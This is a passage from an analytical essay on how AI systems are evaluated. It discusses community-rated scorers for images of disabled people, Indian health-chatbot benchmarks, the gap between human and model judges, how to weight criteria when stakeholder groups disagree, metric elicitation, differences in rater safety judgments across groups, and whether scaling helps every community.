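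They describe the filtering results as evidence of consequential validity, but the test only applies a cutoff to scores and ratings they already had. It doesn't show how the filter would affect anyone who sees the pictures, such as whether it would change the minds of Kenyans who think it isn't worth educating blind children.

### What one person's ratings can show

Each community's lead was its only rater and supplied both the training and test ratings. The researchers gave the leads what Coyne calls authority because each lead had spent months working out priorities with other members. That is a reasonable way to decide who speaks for an organization, but it doesn't show that other members would rate the pictures the same way. The results therefore show only how well a model can predict one well-informed person's ratings. A few members who hadn't worked on the library could have rated the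 test pictures as a check.

The lead of the Kenyan blindness organization rated some pictures again six months later, and κ between the two sets of ratings was 0.54. The researchers treat this as an upper limit for the scorer, whose κ was 0.24. A scorer could exceed this limit if it learned the lead's settled opinion without the lead's occasional slips. Still, the repeat ratings show that much of the disagreement between the scorer and the lead could come from the lead's own inconsistency. Nobody collected repeat ratings from the other two organizations.

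In several cases the lead had become stricter after noticing a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The researchers see this as better judgment rather than random error. If they are right, the scorer learned an earlier, more lenient standard, and the community will have to supply new ratings from time to time.

Before the leads saw the pictures, the researchers also removed the worst ones, such as those with malformed bodies or a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf. This was considerate, but it means nobody knows how the scorers handle such pictures, which a filter on a public image generator would have to catch. Removing them may also have affected the comparison, since general metrics might be better at detecting obvious errors than subtle ones.

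The choice of image generators may also be a problem. The researchers picked three that differed in quality and used the same three for training and testing, so a scorer could do fairly well just by recognizing which generator had made a picture. Calculating τ separately for each generator would show whether this happened.

Swapping the scorers would be another useful check. The two organizations for people with dwarfism used the same 40 test prompts, so the researchers could test how well the Kenyan scorer predicts the American lead's ratings. If it predicted them as well as the American scorer does, it would have learned what makes a good picture of a person with dwarfism, or simply a good picture, rather than what is particular to the Kenyan community.

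### Health questions from people in India

The disability organizations defined the standard, but researchers wrote the test prompts. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), people in India also wrote the test questions for a benchmark of health chatbots.

They first interviewed five Indian health organizations, most of which had already run their own chatbots, and drew eight topics from the interviews, such as maternal health and care for older relatives. Fifteen workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions they might really ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. The workers earned 10 rupees (about 10 pence) per question, and the organizations weren't paid.

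Many medical benchmarks use exam questions. MedMCQA, for example, has multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The workers' questions are less tidy, such as whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever, or what to do when older women at home say a newborn should breastfeed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Exam questions seldom include such disagreements between family and doctors, but new mothers have to deal with them.

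Hamna and colleagues compare their benchmark with five others on seven features, including cultural questions, long answers and ratings by people. Only theirs has all seven, but they chose the features, and some of the other benchmarks have most of them. AfriMed-QA, an African medical benchmark, lacks only the Indian setting.

The new questions are probably closer to real use than exam questions, but the 15 workers who wrote them may not know what an older villager would ask. All were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 had been to university. The examples they saw also influenced them. For instance, one about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites. Their questions tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice. The workers also translated and adapted real questions from a chatbot's records, but Hamna and colleagues left these out of the evaluation,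 partly because many depended on earlier messages.

The community had less influence on the scoring criteria. The health organizations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before answering and to consider a person's family and social situation. But the test allowed only one question and one answer, and the researchers reduced this advice to clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, four criteria that a panel of doctors might well have written too.

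### How the choice of judge changed the results

Hamna and colleagues tested Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company. They didn't run these models on an existing medical benchmark, so their results can't show whether the community's questions changed the ranking. The ranking did change with the judge: comparing answers two at a time, human raters ranked Qwen3 first overall, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. Both ranked Llama last.

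Across individual answers, the human ratings correlated at only about 0.13 with those of either model judge, while the two model judges' ratings correlated at 0.40 with each other. Hamna and colleagues conclude that model judges can't replace people in settings like this. They may well be right, but they don't report how well the human raters agreed with one another, and inconsistent human ratings would also lower the correlation. The model judges also gave nearly every answer top marks, and this lack of variation would lower the correlation too.

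Whether to trust the workers' judgement also depends on the criterion. A Kannada speaker is the right person to decide whether an answer in Kannada is clear. But the workers said they found accuracy hard to judge, so when their judgement of a medical fact differs from GPT-4o's, there is no particular reason to prefer theirs.

In a much larger follow-up, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, in *Samiksha*, collected 23,785 questions in 11 languages about health, law, education and finance. They replaced the question about accuracy with one about whether raters would trust the answer, and added one about local and cultural knowledge. GPT-5's position depended heavily on who judged it and how:

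| Judge and method | GPT-5's rank |
|---|---|
| People scoring one answer at a time | 14th of 14 |
| People choosing between two answers | 2nd of 14 |
| Model judges scoring one answer at a time | 1st of 17 |
| Model judges choosing between two answers | 1st of 14 |

Bhat and colleagues call the gap between people and model judges the "GPT-5 paradox", and suggest that model judges favor something in GPT-5's style. But human raters ranked GPT-5 last when they scored answers one at a time and second when they compared answers side by side, so the rating method explains at least as much of the gap as the type of judge does. In the one-at-a-time scoring, raters ticked each answer's faults, such as excessive length or badly chosen words, and two faults of the same kind were enough for the lowest mark on that criterion. Bhat and colleagues found GPT-5's answers wordy and full of jargon, but a wordy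 answer can collect several ticks and still be more useful than the answer beside it. The one-at-a-time scores were also close, with 2.68 for the best model and 2.43 for GPT-5 on a scale from 1 to 3.

They then tried to make two model judges agree more with people by adding examples of human ratings to the judges' instructions. The judge based on Sarvam-M moved GPT-5 from 1st to 6th, and its ranking of the models agreed much better with the human one. The other judge, which already agreed with people fairly well, improved only slightly. However, the examples came from people scoring one answer at a time. For GPT-5, they moved the judge closer to the ranking based on those scores but further from people's choices between two answers. Before a team trains a judge to match "human preferences", it has to decide whether it trusts people's scores or their choices more.

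Experts may also notice dangers that users don't. Bhat and colleagues held workshops with 11 specialists from six organizations. The health specialists said that when a problem is urgent, a chatbot should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because someone afraid of a diagnosis might try those first. Other users might rate this kind of answer highly because it seems kind and practical.

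The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a partner in the work, says that experts' judgments matched the community's and that the approach "produces better outcomes". But CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives no figures for either claim.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compared a community-made measure with an expert-made measure of the same thing. The picture study compared its scorers with general metrics, and the Indian studies compared human raters with model judges. There is reasonable evidence that training on a community's ratings helps a model predict that community's ratings, but almost none on whether community-made measures work better than measures that experts would make with the same time and money.

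In the picture study, the scorers' advantage might come from having any relevant ratings to learn from, whoever supplied them. To test this, researchers would have to give the community and outside experts equal resources. For example, disability specialists from outside the community could rate the same 300 pictures, and the researchers could train another copy of Phi-4 on those ratings.

The researchers would also need a neutral way to decide which measure was right. Test ratings from the community's lead would favor the lead's own scorer, and ratings from specialists would favor the other one. For a question such as how blind people want to appear in pictures, the best judges are probably blind people who didn't help build either measure. For health advice, ratings aren't enough, because a popular answer can be dangerous. Researchers could also check what people do after reading the answer,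 much as Bean and colleagues checked whether participants chose to stay at home or call an ambulance.

Several people should rate each item without knowing which system produced it. Two recent tests of how chatbots handle mental health did something close to this with clinicians. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three of six clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three of ten clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from, and they recorded their own views before seeing the automatic result. Their agreement was only 0.55, mainly because they differed over when a criterion applied. Since experts can also disagree with each other, a fair comparison of experts and community members should report the agreement within each group.

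With several raters, a project can also test whether a model can stand in for one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that needs only a modest number of rated examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to projects where different people rate different items. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group gets worse. About 100 items are often enough. The test can't work with a single lead, because it depends on measuring how much people agree with one another.

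Showing that one good measure beats another usually takes more data. The researchers would probably have needed three to five times as many test pictures to have a good chance of confirming a gain of 0.15 in τ, like the one over LLaVAScore for Kenyans of short stature. They should also include the worst outputs, and could ask volunteers or specialists to rate those if the community would rather not see them.

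The hospital's team could run a small version of this comparison. Several patients and several clinicians would rate the same 300 conversations for how serious the model's lapses were, and the team would train one scorer on each group's ratings. Other patients would then rate new conversations, and a pharmacist would separately check them for dangerous omissions. If both scorers rank the models in the same order and catch the dangerous omissions, the team can use whichever is cheaper to keep up to date. Otherwise, it should start by reading the conversations where the scorers differ most.

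## When groups disagree about what to count

Suppose the hospital has to choose between two systems. System A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for respectful treatment, while system B scores 0.8 on both. If accuracy carries a share w of the weight and respect carries the rest, B's total is always 0.8, and A wins only if

0.9w + 0.6(1 − w) > 0.8,

which means that w must be more than two-thirds. Whoever chooses the weights therefore chooses the winner.

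The ranking also depends on how each measure is scaled. Suppose no system scores below 0.5 for respect, so the team stretches the range from 0.5 to 1 to run from 0 to 1. A's respect score becomes 0.2 and B's becomes 0.6. With 70% of the weight on accuracy, A won by 0.81 to 0.80 on the old scale but now loses by 0.69 to 0.74. Agreeing that accuracy counts for 70% therefore settles very little until people also agree what a point on each scale is worth.

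### Comparisons that don't depend on the weights

People don't always need exact weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes naming a winner only if it wins under every weighting that people consider acceptable. If patients and clinicians agree that w should be between 0.5 and 0.65, B wins throughout that range and they can stop arguing. If the range is 0.5 to 0.8, there is no winner until somebody adds another assumption, which the team should publish.

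Often one answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one, so any positive weights would favor it. Pan and colleagues found that this was true of 78% of the 30,425 comparisons they took from HUMAINE, a collection of people's ratings of AI systems on four criteria. The answer favored by this rule contradicted the person's own overall choice only 0.9% of the time. Requiring each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight settled another 756 comparisons, but 3.9% of those results contradicted the person's choice. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because someone who likes an answer overall may rate it higher on every criterion.

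When a rubric doesn't weight its criteria, a model judge may apply its own weights without disclosing them. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol 200 pairs of short answers, showing each pair in both orders. In every pair, each answer was better on some criteria, and the instructions didn't explain how to settle such conflicts. The model picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it gave no reason why one criterion should outweigh another. When instructed to declare no winner in a conflict, it always did so. A rubric for a model judge should therefore specify what to do when the criteria conflict.

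### Four ways to combine groups' measures

Now suppose clinicians would put 80% of the weight on accuracy, and patients only 40%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' total | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Patients' total | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Lower of the two | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The team could publish *one weighted score*, such as the average. This gives a clear ranking, but readers can't see which group's view was outweighed. The result also depends on the weight each group gets. If clinicians get three-quarters of the weight, A wins by 0.81 to 0.80.

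An average of people's preferences may also describe almost none of them. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, had 837 American crowd workers choose between two hypothetical hiring models 20 times, and estimated how much weight each person gave to seven metrics. The two largest clusters, with 89% of the people, had no particular leaning on the fairness metrics, but one valued specificity (how many of the unsuccessful applicants the model correctly identifies) over precision (how many of its predicted hires were really hired), and the other did the opposite. Averaging everyone's weights would cancel out much of what these two clusters wanted and obscure the other 92 people's distinct views on fairness. Twenty choices are few for estimating seven weights, though, so some of the differences between people may be noise.

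Giving each group a separate score makes the disagreement visible. The community scorers for pictures of disabled people work this way. But a buyer still has to decide whose score to follow, and each group needs enough raters for a reliable score. People also belong to several groups at once, as when a patient is also a nurse.

*A minimum for every group* protects small groups from being outvoted. If every group's total had to reach 0.75, A would fail because of the patients' score. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, suggest a related approach: judging a system by how well it does for the worst-off group according to that group's own values. But with a minimum, one group could block a system that everyone else prefers, perhaps because of a few unusual ratings. The rule also treats 0.72 from patients and 0.84 from clinicians as points on the same scale. And as Diaz and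 Madaio acknowledge, some groups have toxic values, so somebody has to decide which groups get a minimum, much as Schroeder makes an exception for racist values.

Finally, the team could publish *a set of measures with no total*. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a leaderboard that lets users decide which kinds of prompt to emphasize, instead of giving everyone the same ranking. This suits people choosing a system for themselves, but a hospital manager chooses for patients and may give respect no weight. Developers can also advertise whichever measure makes their system look best.

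The hospital could reasonably set a minimum standard for avoiding dangerous omissions, which a high politeness score should not be able to offset, and publish separate scores for everything else. If it needs a total score, it should publish the weights and how far they can change before a different system ranks first.

### Finding out what weights people want

*Metric elicitation* infers the weights from people's choices between pairs of systems, because most people could say which of two systems they would rather have, but few could say whether accuracy deserves 60% or 65% of the weight. For example, anyone who prefers A to B above must put more than two-thirds of the weight on accuracy. The team could start with two systems that score equally when w is 0.5, so the person's choice shows which half of the range contains their weight. The next pair would score equally at the middle of that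 half. Each answer halves the range, so seven consistent answers narrow its width from 1 to 1/2⁷, or about 0.008.

Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, developed the method for systems that sort cases into two classes, such as cancer and no cancer. In the simplest case, the score is

(1 − a) × TP + a × TN,

where TP is the share of all patients whom the system correctly flags as having cancer, TN is the share it correctly clears, and a is the unknown weight. If a patient has a probability p of cancer, flagging them adds (1 − a)p to the expected score and clearing them adds a(1 − p). Flagging is better when

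(1 − a)p > a(1 − p), or p > a.

So the weight is also the risk at which the person would want the system to raise the alarm. Someone with a = 0.125 would flag anyone with more than a 12.5% chance of cancer, and considers a missed cancer seven times as bad as a false alarm. The published procedure compares systems with different alarm levels and uses four questions for each halving, so seven halvings take 28.

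The method assumes that a person already has a fixed metric in mind, that it is a weighted sum or a ratio of such sums, and that it depends only on how often the system is right and wrong in each class. It also assumes that people answer wrongly only when the two systems are almost equally good by their own metric. No single weight can represent the preference of a doctor who would reject any system that missed more than 5% of cancers, however few false alarms it gave. The simple version, which asks one question per halving, also can't recover from a careless wrong answer. If someone's weight is 0.2 but their first answer puts it above 0.5, the search will stay above 0.5.

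Hiranandani and colleagues recovered the weights almost exactly in simulations, where a formula supplied the answers. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on ten people, all graduates in their twenties, who compared systems for diagnosing breast cancer. The participants' values of a ranged from 0.03 to 0.36, so one person considered a missed cancer less than twice as bad as a false alarm, and two considered it about 30 times as bad. The weights correctly predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's next 15 choices, averaging 91%.

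Ali and colleagues had no simpler method to compare this result with. All ten people cared more about missed cancers, so always predicting that they would choose the system that missed fewer might have worked nearly as well. The interviews gave better support for the general idea. When Ali and colleagues asked people directly how many times worse a missed cancer was, none could answer with full confidence.

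Pan and colleagues ran a larger test with past ratings from 80 people, who had compared AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They inferred each person's range of weights from up to four choices in which the criteria conflicted. For two people, no weights fitted the choices. The inferred weights were enough to decide 110 new comparisons. The person had a clear preference in 106 of these, and in 16 (15%) the weights favoured the answer the person had not preferred. That is far better than guessing, but the error rate is high for a method meant to represent someone's preferences.

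People may not have fixed weights. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and found that their answers to the same question were unstable between sessions. A team should therefore repeat some questions on another day before relying on anyone's weights.

Later work extends elicitation to more complicated choices. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) covers fairness metrics. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds considerations such as money and delay, though it tests its method only on synthetic data. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), people compare policies for allocating hearts on six measures, including the years of life gained and the transplant rate for disadvantaged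 patients. None of these papers settles what to do when two people weight the measures differently. An earlier project on kidney exchange pooled everyone's choices into one set of scores, even though their answers varied greatly. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that pooling assumes people largely agree.

### How much ratings differ between groups

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnicities rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 ratings of each conversation. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a "yes" to any of them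 counted as a rating of "unsafe".

The majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. A majority vote also hides disagreement among the raters, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 consider unsafe still counts as safe. The groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, with Latine raters agreeing most by one measure and White raters by two others.

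*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a similar dataset for AI-generated pictures that several of the same researchers built later. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 pictures, along with the prompts that had produced them, and rated how harmful they found each picture and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The researchers chose pictures that had divided earlier raters, so disagreement is probably less common on ordinary pictures.

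The average differences between groups were real but small. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher rating of personal harm than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and only 0.503 between the youngest and oldest groups. The differences by gender and ethnicity shrank when people judged how harmful others would find a picture.

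Raters in narrower groups sometimes agreed with each other more. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.3 for Black raters aged 28 to 43, but close to 1 for most groups. Researchers who recruited raters by age alone would have missed this difference.

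These differences can change which pictures get flagged. In simulations, five-person panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 pictures, out of 450 in the bias category, that panels of everyone else passed. But only about six people from each ethnic group had rated each picture, so the simulation kept drawing from the same few people, and some of those flags may reflect which individuals happened to rate the picture.

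Experts were stricter than the crowd in DICES, where they flagged more, but in DIVE the trained raters missed many biased pictures that the wider group found harmful. It is also hard to find a cheap substitute for a diverse panel. When Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small language model to rate pictures as a member of a given group, its ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.23 with that group's.

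### Telling disagreement from noise

Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from carelessness, confusing questions and poor items. They removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This reduces noise, but it could also remove someone who honestly thought every conversation was safe.

Small groups often seem to disagree by chance. Suppose six of ten patients and four of ten clinicians call one of the model's lapses serious. The standard error of that 20-point gap is √(0.24/10 + 0.24/10), or about 22 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, the standard error would be about 7 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A team with many items can also shuffle the group labels at random, count the apparent disagreements, and see whether the real labels produce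 more.

Having people rate the same items more than once helps distinguish stable disagreement between groups from inconsistent rating. If patients contradict their own earlier ratings about as often as they contradict the clinicians, there may be little stable disagreement to report. But if each person is consistent and the two groups still differ, averaging more ratings won't remove the difference.

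When groups disagree, they may be scoring the answers differently rather than weighting the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues used the ratings from 80 people to test the rule that a winner must be better on at least one of the three criteria and worse on none. The rule contradicted people's overall choices in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons with their own scores, and in 28.8% with the average scores of three other raters in their place. The rule has no weights, so the raters must have differed over how truthful, helpful or harmless the answers were. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, but agreeing on weights wouldn't have removed it.

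People may also disagree about the definition of fairness. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) breaks unfairness into the harm or benefit at stake, the traits that shouldn't affect who gets it, and the reasons that can justify a difference. Patients and clinicians might agree that a patient's first language shouldn't affect how well the model remembers their history, but disagree about whether it may remember more about sicker patients. Using this breakdown, they would know to discuss which reasons can justify a difference. Evidence alone won't settle that dispute, so someone has to choose one definition or report a separate score for each.

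### Whether larger models are better for everyone

Diaz and Madaio apply the problem of conflicting values to scaling laws, in particular to the claim that models improve as their training data grows. Their argument has four steps:

1. A score depends on whose data the evaluators use.
2. As a dataset grows, it tends to include more communities.
3. Communities can have incompatible ideas of what makes a model good, and so need different metrics.
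4. The risk that a single metric is badly wrong for some community therefore grows with the data.

Suppose quality starts at 0.6 for everyone, and a larger model raises it to 0.8 for 90% of users and lowers it to 0.4 for the other 10%, with each group judging by its own standard. The average rises to 0.76, so the larger model looks better.

Breaking the usual metric down by group might not reveal that groups disagree about what to count. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) discusses people who use devices to speak. One of these users might prefer a voice whose rhythm suits their identity, even if it pronounces words less accurately. A pronunciation test would rank that voice low for every group, including the people who would choose it.

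Diaz and Madaio make a conceptual argument without new measurements, but they cite cases in which scale made models worse. In one, models trained on a larger set of images were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminals. In another, from 2021, larger models answered questions less truthfully. These cases show that scale can do harm, but not that communities' metrics conflict. The truthfulness finding also didn't hold for the later models that Ren and colleagues studied, whose TruthfulQA scores rose with capability.

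The best counter-argument is that a system can improve on incompatible metrics at the same time. Patients and clinicians disagree about A and B, but both would prefer a system C that scored 0.95 for accuracy and 0.85 for respect, however they weighted the two. If larger models are better at understanding people and following their instructions, they may improve by many communities' standards at once. A single metric would then misstate the size of the gain for some people, but not its direction. Covering more communities also gives developers data about people whom their models used to serve badly.

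This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that larger models generally get worse for minorities. It doesn't refute Diaz and Madaio's more cautious claim about risk, because a rising average can't show that every community gained. They suggest letting communities help choose the metrics and checking whether the scaling law holds for each community. If scores rose with scale for every community, the disagreement would matter for choosing between models of similar quality but not for judging overall progress. Even then, the results would leave out communities that nobody had identified and those that refuse to supply data because it could put them at risk.
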